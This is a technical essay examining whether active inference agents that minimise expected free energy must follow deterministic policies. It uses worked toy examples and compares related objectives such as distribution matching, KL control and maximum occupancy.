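The proof allows the agent to choose in any way, including at random, among actions that tie for best. How much freedom this gives the agent depends on how common ties are.

A slight change in C can break a tie between two doors. If C is 0.5 for both states, the scores are equal and the agent may take either door or choose at random. If C is 0.5001 and 0.4999, the scores differ by 0.0004 and the best policy is to take the first door every time. Exact minimisation depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gap. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make this point about a grid in which C is almost uniform but slightly higher at the location of the food. They write that in a deterministic world, even a tiny increase is enough to make the agent settle on that one square.

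The bump determines the agent's destination, but not necessarily its route. Suppose the agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid, and the food is two squares up and two to the right. There are six shortest routes. If C is the same for every square except the one with the food, all six have the same score, and an agent that breaks ties at random will vary its route from one trip to the next. Only further differences in C between the squares along the way would single out one route.

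If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, their scores are equal whatever preferences C encodes. For example, when the night guard presses one of ten buttons that do nothing, minimising G gives the guard no reason either to vary the button or to keep pressing the same one. Non-uniform preferences therefore remove only ties between actions whose consequences differ in how much the agent likes them, though those are usually the ties of interest.

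### The same result for reward maximisers

The proof closely follows a classical result about agents that maximise reward. Da Costa and colleagues set out that result in their paper on reward maximisation, for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, actions and steps. A best policy always exists, and a policy is best exactly when, in every state and at every step, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected future reward. Choosing one such action each time gives a best policy that is deterministic, so a reward maximiser never needs to randomise. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies.

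Their version of the theorem attaches rewards to states, but they note that it also covers rewards that depend on the action if the previous state and action are counted as part of the current state. The result about G then follows by setting the reward for taking action a in state s to −g(s,a). An agent that minimises total G is then maximising total reward in an ordinary decision process, so the classical theorem applies. The proof therefore places one form of active inference in a very large class of theories whose best policies are deterministic, rather than revealing a defect peculiar to free energy.

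In a deterministic world, only one next state is possible after each action, so the entropy of the next state is zero and g is −ln C(s′). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that, with an endless discounted future, minimising G is then the same as maximising a reward of ln C(s′) at each step.

They also conclude that an agent that likes all living states equally will maximise survival. Suppose there are 100 living states, each with C of about 0.01, and a state of death with C of one in a million. Each step alive brings a reward of −4.6 and each step dead brings −13.8. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so we can treat these as 0 and −9.2. If the agent has several ways to stay alive for certain, they all tie, and the theory doesn't determine which it will follow.

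If the world is noisy, an agent with uniform preferences is no longer indifferent. With V equally preferred living states and no risk of death, g(s,a) equals ln V minus the entropy of the next state, so the agent seeks actions with unpredictable results. This is very close to the maximum occupancy principle with the weight on action entropy, α, set to zero. By the same argument, a maximum occupancy agent with α at zero would also have a deterministic best policy, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require α to be positive. The theorem doesn't apply to their agents because those agents are rewarded for varied action, not because they lack preferred states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves call this difference between the two approaches essential.

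Da Costa and colleagues proved that active inference maximises reward one step ahead under the standard scheme and over any finite number of steps under sophisticated inference, but their theorems assume infinitely sharp preferences. In a deterministic world, minimising G maximises reward without that assumption. If C(s) is proportional to exp(βR(s)), then ln C is βR minus a constant, so the lowest G brings the highest reward however weak the preferences are. In a noisy world, G also depends on the entropy of the next state, which can change the best action, as it did when the lizard chose the rock over the burrow. That entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states, whereas the differences due to reward grow with β, so reward determines the choice once β is large enough. The best policy is deterministic whatever the value of β, and the lizard has a single best action under either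 set of preferences.

The proof applies most directly to sophisticated inference with the best action at every future step, because both use the same backward induction. The standard scheme is also deterministic apart from ties, but only because it takes the most probable action. It doesn't always find the policy that the proof identifies as best.

### When the agent is unsure of its state

Most active inference models give the agent incomplete information, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* objects that the critics' experiments gave it full information. In that paper, Alex Kiefer, a researcher at the company VERSES and at Monash University, notes that the ambiguity term in G has no effect under full observation. Full observation also removes the usual motivation for the theory, that agents have to infer the state of their surroundings.

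This is a fair objection to the experiments, but it doesn't rescue variability from the proof. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extend the argument to hidden states by treating the agent's belief, b, as part of its state. The belief sums up everything in the agent's past observations that bears on its choice. If the agent knows how the world works, it also knows how likely each new belief is after each action. The pair (s,b) then behaves like the state of an ordinary, fully observed process, and the goal is

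G(s,b) = Σ π(a|s,b) G(s,b,a).

G(s,b,a) now includes ambiguity as well as risk, but the objective is still an average of G over actions. The policy that minimises it puts all its probability on the action with the lowest G, unless several actions tie. Letting the precision go to infinity in the paper's softmax rule gives the same result.

Such a policy can look varied to an observer, who sees where the agent is but not what it believes. In the simplest version of their grid, a corner with food still has it at the next step with probability 0.8, and an empty corner refills with probability 0.2. An agent that has just seen food and walks away should believe that food is there with probability 0.80 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. A deterministic policy might make it turn back on a given square when that probability is 0.80 and walk on when it is 0.61.

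The same applies to agents that are still learning. Friston and colleagues simulated a rat over 32 trials in a T-shaped maze, with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm held it. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left. The rat consulted the cue at first, but from about the sixteenth trial it went straight to the left arm. It started every trial in the same place, but its best action changed because its beliefs had changed.

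If the agent's inferences are only approximate, it may take an action that isn't the best, but it will still repeat that action whenever it has the same beliefs. Forgetting is a more serious exception, because an agent with no memory can do better by randomising. Suppose an agent is at one end of a row of three squares with food in the middle, and both ends look the same. If it remembers what it has done, it can step right and, if it hits a wall, step left. If it remembers nothing, always stepping in the same direction leaves it stuck against the wall half of the time, whereas tossing a coin before each step gets it to the food in two tries on average. The proof excludes this case because it lets the policy depend on the full state, or on a belief that preserves all the relevant information from the past, but a real animal with a poor memory may have good reason to randomise.

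### When the world responds to the policy

The premise about known dynamics also requires the result of an action to depend on the action and not on the policy that produced it. This can fail when others respond to the policy. Suppose a footballer takes penalties against a goalkeeper who always dives to the side the footballer uses more often. The footballer never scores by always shooting to the same side, but scores half of the time by shooting left and right with equal probability. The chance that a shot to the left goes in depends on π, so the objective is no longer linear in π, and a mixture can be better than any deterministic policy.

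If the footballer knows exactly what the keeper expects, that expectation becomes part of the state. The earlier argument then applies again, and the best policy is to shoot to the side the keeper doesn't expect. Randomness helps when the keeper can anticipate the footballer's policy but the footballer can't anticipate the keeper. Prey fleeing an experienced predator may be in a similar position. The proof doesn't cover such cases, and neither do models in which the environment follows fixed probabilities.

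The premise that preferences factorise over time matters much less. If an agent wants to spend three steps in three different rooms, its best third move depends on where it was on the first step, which it can't tell from its current location. But if the state includes the rooms it has visited, each history has a best action or a tie, and the policy is again deterministic. Similarly, an agent whose preferences change with time, such as one that wants food at noon and sleep at midnight, can follow a fixed policy that takes the hour into account.

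### When the agent doesn't choose exactly

The last premise, exact minimisation, rules out an agent that draws its actions from the softmax rule. For the two doors with C = 0.6 and C = 0.4, that rule gives:

| Precision k | Chance of first door | Action entropy | Average G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.578 |
| 16 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.511 |

At a precision of 1, the agent chooses each door with exactly the probability that its preferences assign to the state behind it. This variety makes its average G higher than the 0.511 it could achieve. At a precision of 16, its choices vary very little and its average G is close to 0.511.

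A moderate precision doesn't guarantee varied behaviour, however, because the effect of k depends on how far apart the scores are. In the table, the agent's choice affects a single step. Suppose instead that the door locks behind the agent, which must then spend 20 steps in the state it chose. The gap between the scores grows from 0.405 to 8.1, and the chance of taking the first door rises from 0.60 to 0.9997, still at a precision of 1. An agent that could choose again at every step would have the smaller gap each time and keep using both doors. Softmax agents therefore tend to vary in choices they can easily reverse and to be nearly deterministic in ones with long-lasting consequences.

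### Whether the randomness belongs to the theory

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a softmax agent varies its actions, but they disagree about whether this variation follows from active inference or is noise the modeller added.

Kiefer argues for the first view. Variational inference keeps beliefs about any unknown as spread out as the other terms in the free energy allow, and an agent that plans by inference treats its course of action as an unknown. The generalised free energy therefore includes the bonus for varied action. In this version, average G is only part of the goal, so the proof's second premise is false. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* concedes that this can't be shown from G alone.

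In their paper on sophisticated inference, Friston and colleagues derive the softmax rule from the same quantity. Da Costa and colleagues add that active inference can produce random exploration if the agent samples from its beliefs about action sequences instead of choosing the most probable sequence.

The critics can reply by citing proponents' own simulations. After deriving the softmax distribution, Friston and colleagues have the agent take the most probable action in all their simulations, and they call the results "deterministic realisations of (Bayes) optimal behaviour". If the theory required agents to sample their actions, these simulations would depart from it.

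An agent can also have uncertain beliefs without acting at random. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of one illness and a 40 per cent chance of another doesn't choose the treatment by flipping a weighted coin. Free energy explains why the agent's distribution over actions should be spread out, but the agent needs a further rule to choose an action using that distribution.

The best reply is that a belief about one's own action differs from a belief about an illness, because the agent can make it true or false. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors believes it will take the first with probability 0.60 but always takes it. Its model of itself is then wrong, and it could predict its own behaviour better by becoming certain. An agent that samples its actions from its beliefs doesn't have this mismatch. Sampling is therefore the more natural rule in a theory where agents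 act as they expect to. But this doesn't make it compulsory, because an agent that always takes the first door and expects to do so is equally consistent.

Another argument, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stress, is that the modeller sets the precision from outside, so the agent doesn't determine how random its own behaviour is. The generalised free energy fixes the precision at 1, but the modeller can still adjust the randomness by changing the preferences. An agent with a precision of 4 and preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 takes the first door 84 per cent of the time, and so does an agent with a precision of 1 and preferences of 0.84 and 0.16. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them choose between these doors. Unless something independent of behaviour fixes the preferences, C, the theory allows variability but doesn't predict how much.

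One could also treat precision as a measure of the agent's limits. The softmax policy has the lowest average G of all policies with the same action entropy. If an animal can only make its choices consistent up to a point, because it lacks the time or brainpower to tell good options from slightly better ones, softmax describes the best it can do. That gives precision a definite meaning, but on this reading variability raises average G, and the agent would avoid it if it could.

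The versions of softmax choice also differ in whether the agent values being able to vary its actions later. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms it likes equally. One has a single exit and the other has two, and all three exits lead to equally preferred states. The three possible action sequences then have the same G. An agent that draws one of them at random will enter the room with two exits two times out of three, so in effect it favours the room where it will have more choice.

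Sophisticated inference gives a different result because the recursive formula of Friston and colleagues, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also use, includes in a room's score the average score of what the agent would do there. That average is the same for both rooms, so the agent enters each half of the time. It varies its actions when it has a choice, but it doesn't seek out places that offer one. A maximum occupancy agent does, because its goal is future action entropy. With a discount factor close to 1, it would enter the room with two exits about two times in three, like the agent that draws whole sequences.

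So Kiefer's reply works best for a version of active inference that counts the entropy of whole courses of action. That version is closely related to the critics' own proposal. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning is an established method that rewards agents both for reaching goals and for acting unpredictably. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that, when next-state entropy has no weight, their principle is this method with the reward for goals set to zero. If the reward is −g(s,a) instead, the method yields an active inference agent with a bonus for varied action at every future step. The proof doesn't apply to such an agent, but it does apply to one that minimises only expected G. Many published agents are of that second kind or simply take the best-scoring action.

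### What a fixed policy leaves open

How much a deterministic policy restricts an agent depends on the agent's world. The restriction is severe in a deterministic world with finitely many states, where the agent's path entropy is zero. If the policy doesn't change with time, the agent must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. If the agent can stay put and is far-sighted enough, it will go to the state it most prefers among those it can reach and remain there.

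In a noisy world, a deterministic policy can still lead to varied states. Suppose that the preferred distribution C assigns probability 0.5 to each of two states, and that the agent chooses between two doors. The first door always leads to the first state. Behind the second, a fair coin decides between the two states. The first door has a score of −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The second reproduces C exactly, so its score is zero, the lowest possible, and the agent always chooses it. The agent's action entropy is therefore zero, while the entropy of the state it reaches is ln 2, the highest possible for two states. If the agent faces this choice ten times, the same fixed policy can produce any of 1,024 equally likely paths.

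This can also happen when the preferences are uneven. If the agent that preferred its two states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 had a coin-flip door as a third option, that door would score 0.02, far below the 0.511 of its favourite sure door. The agent would choose the coin-flip door every time and reach its less preferred state half the time.

But if the agent has only two doors, each leading to a different state with certainty, and C is 0.5 and 0.5, it could toss its own coin to choose between them. An observer who saw only where it ended up could not distinguish this from the coin-flip door. Yet its score would be 0.693 instead of zero, the same as if it took the first door every time.

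## Matching a distribution and expecting a match are different goals

An agent can minimise the distance between actual and desired states in two ways. It can measure the distance for each action it might take and average the results, or it can work out how often it will reach each state overall and measure the distance between those frequencies and the desired ones. The proof of determinism concerns the average, and an agent that minimises the overall distance may have to vary its actions. An agent that tosses its own coin between two doors has a worse average than one that takes the coin-flip door, although both reach the same states equally often.

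### The cost of varying actions

Let p_π(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) be the distribution of the next state for someone who knows the agent's policy but not which action it will take. For any action and next state,

ln [p(s′|s,a)/C(s′)] = ln [p(s′|s,a)/p_π(s′|s)] + ln [p_π(s′|s)/C(s′)].

Averaging both sides over actions and next states gives

Σ π(a|s) KL(p(s′|s,a)‖C) = KL(p_π(s′|s)‖C) + I(A;S′|s).

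The left side is the averaged score, which the proof shows is lowest for a deterministic policy. The first term on the right is the mismatch between where the agent ends up and where it prefers to be. The last term is the mutual information between the action and the next state.

For the two doors that lead to states with C = 0.6 and C = 0.4, the terms are:

| Chance of first door | Mismatch | Mutual information | Averaged score |
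|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.500 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

At 0.6 the agent matches its preferences perfectly, so the whole averaged score of 0.673 is mutual information. The mismatch is a convex function of the policy with its minimum at 0.6, while the mutual information is concave. Their curvatures cancel exactly, so the sum is a straight line with its minimum at one end.

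The averaged score therefore penalises an agent for varying its actions when those actions affect the next state. An agent that always takes the first door controls where it goes but isn't penalised, because its action is never in doubt and so the mutual information between action and next state is zero. An agent that varies between buttons that do nothing isn't penalised either. Empowerment is nearly the reverse, since it treats this mutual information as a benefit.

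### Several steps

Suppose the agent takes T steps from a known start, and its policy depends only on its current state and the time. Its preference for a path is again the product of its preferences for the states along it. Applying the identity at each step and adding up gives

Σ E[KL(p(s_t|s_{t−1},a_{t−1})‖C)] = KL(p_π(s_1,…,s_T)‖C(s_1)⋯C(s_T)) + Σ I(A_{t−1};S_t|S_{t−1}).

The averaged score now equals the mismatch between whole paths plus the mutual information at each step, given the state the agent is in.

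One could also ignore the order of states and compare C only with the share of time spent in each state. The four night guards show how much these measures can differ. Suppose C is 0.1 for each of the ten rooms and the fixed-order guard completes whole rounds.

| Guard | Mismatch of time shares | Mismatch of paths, per step | Averaged score, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks the rooms in a fixed order | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
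| Picks the next room at random | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Presses the only button of a random lift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in one room, pressing useless buttons | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The guard with a fixed route follows a deterministic policy and matches the time shares perfectly. The policy does not match the preferred distribution of paths, which is the one a ten-sided die would produce. The averaged score is the same for this guard, the one who roams at random, and the one who never leaves the room.

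### Matching paths and path entropy

Suppose now that there are V equally preferred states and that each action leads with certainty to its own state. Every action then has a score of ln V, so an agent that minimises the averaged score is indifferent between all policies. The mismatch between paths is

T ln V − H(S_1,…,S_T),

so an agent that matches paths as closely as it can will maximise path entropy. Each state reveals the action that led to it, which means that the path entropy is the sum of the action entropies along the way. A maximum occupancy agent in the same world maximises that sum too, apart from discounting.

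The earlier example had two rooms, one with a single exit and one with two. The closest match makes all three paths equally likely, which gives a path entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Entering each room half the time gives 1.04. The path-matching agent therefore enters the room with two exits two-thirds of the time.

With uneven preferences, the mismatch also includes the expected surprise, −E[Σ ln C(s_t)]. Minimising the mismatch is then maximum entropy reinforcement learning with a reward of ln C at each step. This doesn't always produce varied behaviour. When the two doors lock behind the agent for 20 steps, the best path-matching policy is as close to deterministic as the softmax agent's. Choosing the doors with a 60–40 split would match the preferred share of time in each state across many such agents. But under the preferred distribution each step is an independent draw, so 20 steps in a row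 in the less preferred state are about 3,000 times less probable than 20 in the other.

Matching paths and maximising occupancy differ when several actions have the same effect. A maximum occupancy agent gains entropy by varying those actions, but this changes neither the path of states nor the match. Discounting also changes the meaning of the goal. A discounted sum of step-by-step mismatches is the total mismatch averaged over walks of random length, in which each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last, rather than the divergence between two fixed distributions of paths. With uniform preferences, minimising this sum still maximises discounted path entropy.

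Absorbing states such as death cause more trouble. If death is one of the V equally preferred states, a step spent dead adds ln V to the mismatch, the same as a fully predictable step alive. If C is much lower for death than for any living state, a step spent dead adds more than a predictable living one, so the path-matching agent has a reason to avoid death beyond the loss of path entropy. If C is zero for death, any risk of dying makes the mismatch infinite, so an agent that can't remove that risk has no basis for choosing between policies.

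### Matching the time spent in each state

*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent to visit states in proportion to a target distribution C, with the aim of learning a single exploratory policy that can be reused across many later tasks. The agent minimises KL(ρ_π‖C), where ρ_π(s) is the expected share of an episode that it spends in state s. This amounts to a reward of ln C(s) − ln ρ_π(s), which is positive in states that the agent visits less often than C specifies. Without the second term, the agent would head for the state with the highest C.

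The second term also makes the reward depend on the policy, which takes the problem outside ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary expected reward is linear in the shares of time, so some deterministic policy always maximises it. A KL divergence is convex in those shares, so its minimum can be a mixture that no deterministic policy can reach. Problems like this are usually called convex Markov decision processes. Lee and colleagues credit Hazan and colleagues with earlier work on this class of goals.

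The algorithm alternates between fitting a model of the states the agent visited under its past policies and training a new policy to visit the states it rarely reached. After training, the agent picks one of its past policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its behaviour therefore varies between episodes, though it may act deterministically within each one.

An agent can match time shares even if its choices are predictable. Suppose it returns to the hall with the two doors after every visit. If it takes the first door three times and the second twice in every five visits, it matches preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. It can do this with a deterministic policy if it keeps count. The mismatch of its paths remains 0.673 per visit, because anyone who knows the schedule can predict every choice.

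The active inference literature sometimes treats matching and the averaged score as the same goal. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, calls the negative of G, for an agent that observes its state, "precisely the well-known distribution matching objective" and cites the results of Lee and colleagues as evidence that it improves exploration. But Lee and colleagues measure the states a policy visits overall. Wei uses the score of each action as a reward in an ordinary decision process, which has a deterministic best policy. The results of Lee and colleagues are therefore not evidence that minimising G improves exploration.

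### Paying to depart from a default

Another way to keep choice random is to charge the agent for being too selective. *KL control* does this by comparing the agent's behaviour with a default. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* credits the formulation to Emanuel Todorov, who showed that this kind of charge makes the equation for the best policy linear, and so much easier to solve. In a deterministic maze, according to *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, the agent's gain in each state is

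r(s) − λ KL(π‖π_d),

where r is the reward, π_d is the default policy and λ sets the price of departing from it.

By the argument that gave the softmax rule, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to π_d(a) exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the value of what follows. Suppose the default policy picks each of the two doors with equal probability and the reward is ln C. The agent then takes the first door with probability 0.53 if λ is 4, 0.60 if it is 1 and 0.84 if it is 0.25. As long as λ is positive and the values are finite, every action that has a positive probability under the default keeps one under the best policy.

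At λ = 1 this is the same as matching paths, provided that every state has the same number of exits and the default treats them equally. If the number of exits varies between states, the two goals differ. In the two-room example, an agent can follow an even default in both rooms without penalty, so it enters each half the time and doesn't favour the room with two exits. Its randomness comes from the default, which the modeller has to choose along with λ. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* models animal behaviour with the same trade-off, using the animal's uncontrolled movements as the default.

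In a noisy world, KL control penalises the divergence between the state transitions the agent causes and those that would occur without control (*On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*). This can keep the states varied without making the actions random. In the robot model of *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, the control signal shifts the average next position, and noise spreads the result around it. The penalty for each control setting then depends on the size of the shift. The linear argument applies again when these penalties are averaged over settings, so the robot does best with one setting in each state unless several tie.

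### A target for actions and outcomes together

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, including Friston, 2020) proposes a more general goal. The agent minimises the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of everything in the system (including inputs, internal variables and actions) and a target joint distribution. Different choices of variables and target produce many known goals.

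For a single choice with a known state, the goal is KL(p(a,s′)‖τ(a,s′)), where τ is the target. Suppose that the target treats actions and next states as independent, with C for the states and equal probabilities for n actions. The divergence is then

averaged score − H(A) + ln n.

This is the softmax agent's objective with a precision of 1, plus a constant. With two doors, the best policy takes the first door 60 per cent of the time. The divergence is still 0.693 under that policy, because the door and the next state are independent in the target distribution, while in fact one determines the other.

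A more expressive target can include that dependence. The divergence becomes

averaged score − E[ln τ(a|s′) − ln π(a)],

where τ(a|s′) is the target's estimate of which action led to the next state. The subtracted term is at most the mutual information, and equals it when the estimate is accurate. It then exactly cancels the penalty in the averaged score, leaving only the mismatch. At 0.6 the divergence is zero. Hafner and colleagues identify the independent target with action entropy and the expressive one with empowerment. An agent with the first kind of target has a reason to vary which useless button it presses, and an agent with the second has none.

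Hafner and colleagues also write that the entropy of inputs is constant in deterministic environments, so matching reduces to minimising surprise. This holds for a fixed course of action but not for an agent that can randomise. With the two doors, the entropy of the next state is zero if the agent always takes the same door and 0.693 if it tosses a coin. Dropping this entropy removes the part of the goal that makes randomising worthwhile. Hafner and colleagues add that terms for information gain stop their agents from collapsing to trivial solutions, but this is a different source of varied behaviour.

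### Two peaks and two doors

In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) sorts goals for action into two groups. An agent with an *evidence objective* maximises the average of ln C(o) over the observations it predicts. An agent with a *divergence objective* minimises the KL divergence between its predicted observations and C. The divergence objective therefore favours varied outcomes, as G does for a known state.

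A numerical example in the thesis shows the difference. The preferred distribution has two peaks, one centred on 1 and a narrower one centred on 4. The predicted distribution also has two components, with adjustable centres and widths. Optimising the evidence objective narrows the predicted distribution to a sharp spike at the highest point of the preferred distribution, whereas optimising the divergence objective reproduces both peaks almost exactly.

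Millidge defines both objectives for a given action sequence, but the illustration adjusts the predicted distribution directly, as if the agent had an action sequence for every possible distribution. A real agent has to choose from the sequences available to it, so the illustration doesn't show that an agent would sometimes pursue one peak and sometimes the other. If the choice is between two doors, each with a guaranteed outcome, the first door is best under both objectives, with a score of 0.511.

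The two objectives lead to different choices once the coin-flip door is also available. An agent with the divergence objective always takes that door, but the door's expected surprise is 0.714, so an agent with the evidence objective still takes the first one. The objectives therefore differ in whether they favour uncertain outcomes. An agent that averages the divergence over action sequences has no reason to choose randomly between those sequences.

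The thesis includes KL control among the divergence objectives, but defines it as minimising the divergence between the states an agent reaches and the states it desires. In Todorov's version, the divergence is from uncontrolled behaviour, and preferences enter separately as rewards.

### Whether an agent should match its preferences

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, trace part of the confusion to the term "free energy", which covers two ideas. The first, free energy from constraints, is a trade-off between an average cost and entropy. It supports reading softmax choice as the best an agent with limited resources can do. KL divergence is the natural measure of deliberation effort if deciding in several stages must take the same total effort as deciding at once.

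The second idea is variational free energy, which measures how far a trial distribution is from a reference function. It doesn't assume any trade-off. Writing the reference as exp(−βE) is always possible and makes the two formulas look alike, but Gottwald and Braun point out that this doesn't explain why there should be a cost E or a trade-off parameter β. In active inference, the reference therefore already determines how random the fitted policy will be. If a modeller builds exp(−G) into the reference for actions, the fitted policy is a softmax.

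They then ask whether an agent should match its preferred distribution or choose actions that make preferred outcomes likely. Suppose an agent can dig for treasure or eat a snack. Digging yields treasure 20 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, while the snack is certain. Let the preferred distribution, C, assign 0.9 to treasure, 0.09 to the snack and 0.01 to nothing, and suppose the agent has no initial bias between the actions.

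| Rule | Chance of digging |
|---|---|
| Draw a goal from C, then infer which action led to it | 0.91 |
| Infer the action on the assumption that it succeeds | 0.68 |
| Softmax on G, with a precision of 1 | 0.31 |
| Softmax on expected surprise, with a precision of 1 | 0.21 |
| Lowest G, or lowest expected surprise | 0 |

The first rule does not depend on how achievable a goal is, so it would give the same answer even if digging found treasure only once in a thousand attempts. Gottwald and Braun object to conditioning directly on preferences for this reason. The second rule, which machine learning researchers call control as inference, weights the desirability of each outcome by how likely the action is to produce it. Gottwald and Braun show that one version of active inference, which multiplies the preferences directly into the agent's model, is a special case of this rule.

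### What planning adds to inference

The digging example also shows a problem with the second rule, which is that the agent infers that it will be lucky as well as what to do. Given that it digs and that things go well, it infers that it will find treasure with probability 0.18/0.188, or 0.96, but the true probability is 0.20.

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) start from the variational free energy of a model that includes the agent's preferences. Minimising this free energy alone leaves a random policy, because it includes the bonus for varied action. They identify this plain inference with KL control, and say it can settle on favourable states that the policy alone could not bring about.

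They cancel the bonus by adding the entropy of actions given the state, summed over the steps of the plan, a correction they take from work on planning by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. The correction, they say, penalises uncertainty about actions, "pushing the agent toward a deterministic policy". They argue that proper planning with expected free energy needs both this correction and terms for gathering information.

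In the digging example, however, the correction alone removes the randomness but leaves the reliance on luck. If the agent's beliefs about outcomes are free to shift towards its preferences, the corrected score of an action is −ln Σ p(s′|a) C(s′). The score is 1.67 for digging and 2.41 for the snack, so the agent digs every time. This policy achieves the highest average value of C, but that average depends heavily on the lucky outcomes. Holding the beliefs about outcomes at their true probabilities, without the correction, removes the reliance on luck but leaves the randomness.

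| Chance of digging | Beliefs about outcomes free to shift | Beliefs held at the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| With the correction | 1 | 0 |

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use both measures, keeping the correction and fixing the transitions to those of the agent's model. They argue that an agent whose beliefs about transitions are left free favours plans in which it reaches its goal by chance. With both measures in place, their objective is an average of costs with no bonus for varied action, so the linear argument applies and the best policy is deterministic apart from ties.

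This work matters for the dispute because it comes from researchers who develop active inference, and they deliberately remove the action entropy that Kiefer cites from the free energy to defend variability. But the lower left and upper right cells of the table show that unrealistic beliefs and random choice are separate. An agent can be realistic about its chances and still choose at random, so the need to avoid wishful thinking doesn't by itself justify a deterministic policy.

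Nuijten and colleagues tested their corrections in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid with hidden holes. Its sensors are less reliable at a distance, but it can spend one step on a scan that makes them almost perfect from then on.
- In RockSample, three rocks on a four-by-four grid may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from afar with a noisy sensor, sample it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1.
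- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, guided by noisy signals from neighbouring squares. A scan sharpens the signals for one step only.

The corrections were added in stages. The correction for planning came before one that rewards varied next states, and the full method also includes corrections for ambiguity and novelty.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
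|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With next-state entropy as well | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full method | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The planning correction made little difference on its own. In Frozen Lake the confidence intervals with and without it overlap, and in RockSample agents with and without it walked straight to the exit. Wumpus World showed the only clear gain, which was small. The observation terms accounted for most of the improvement in Frozen Lake and RockSample. In RockSample, only the full method checked the rocks, and it collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones. An older method from the same group, which handles ambiguity but not novelty, did as well as the full method in Frozen Lake, with 95.6 per cent, but no better than the planning correction alone in the other two worlds.

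Nuijten and colleagues did not test the full method with the planning correction removed. Their results therefore show that seeking information helps these agents, but not that keeping the bonus for varied action would make them do worse.

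## Curiosity, the dark room and what remains after learning

Seeking information seems to conflict with a theory that starts from avoiding surprise. Almost nothing surprises an animal in a dark, silent room, so one might expect an animal that avoids surprise to find such a room and stay there. This objection, the dark room problem, is older than the collapse claim, and one of the main replies to it relies on the information term in G.

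### The argument and the first reply

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma about the probabilities that determine surprise. If they are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, an animal minimises surprise by going to the least stimulating place it can find. If the animal can interpret the data in any way, some interpretation will make whatever it does count as reducing surprise, and the theory becomes true by definition.

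To illustrate the second possibility, Thornton imagines camera robots at a football ground, all of them reducing surprise and each with a pink blob in the corner of its image. One robot assumes that images consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another finds untextured areas improbable and wanders the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

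Friston replies that a dark room makes sensory input uniform, but surprise also depends on what the animal expects. Someone who turns up for a football match and finds the ground empty receives little stimulation and is still surprised. Species that live in dark caves do expect darkness.

For example, suppose an animal can move freely between a garden, a house and a cellar, and its preferred distribution, C, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05.

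| Where the animal spends its time | Entropy of visited states | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark cellar | 0 | 3.00 |
| Always in the garden | 0 | 0.69 |
| In all three, in proportion to C | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Friston's reply works against the cellar, which is the worst of these options. But an animal has the lowest average surprise if it never leaves the garden. G gives the same answer here, because the outcome of each move is certain. The garden is also a dark room in the sense that *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines, which is the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its prediction errors, the mismatches between what it senses and what it predicts.

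The dark room objection is that the agent will seek out dull states, whereas the collapse claim is that it will repeat itself in whatever states it prefers. Friston's reply answers only the dark room objection. An agent in dull surroundings also need not repeat itself. For example, a prisoner pacing at random in a dark cell has a high action entropy.

Friston adds that an animal in a changing world must have a model that includes wandering from state to state. Such a model gets the animal moving, but its movements need not vary. As with the two doors, its surprise is lowest if it always makes the move it rates as more likely.

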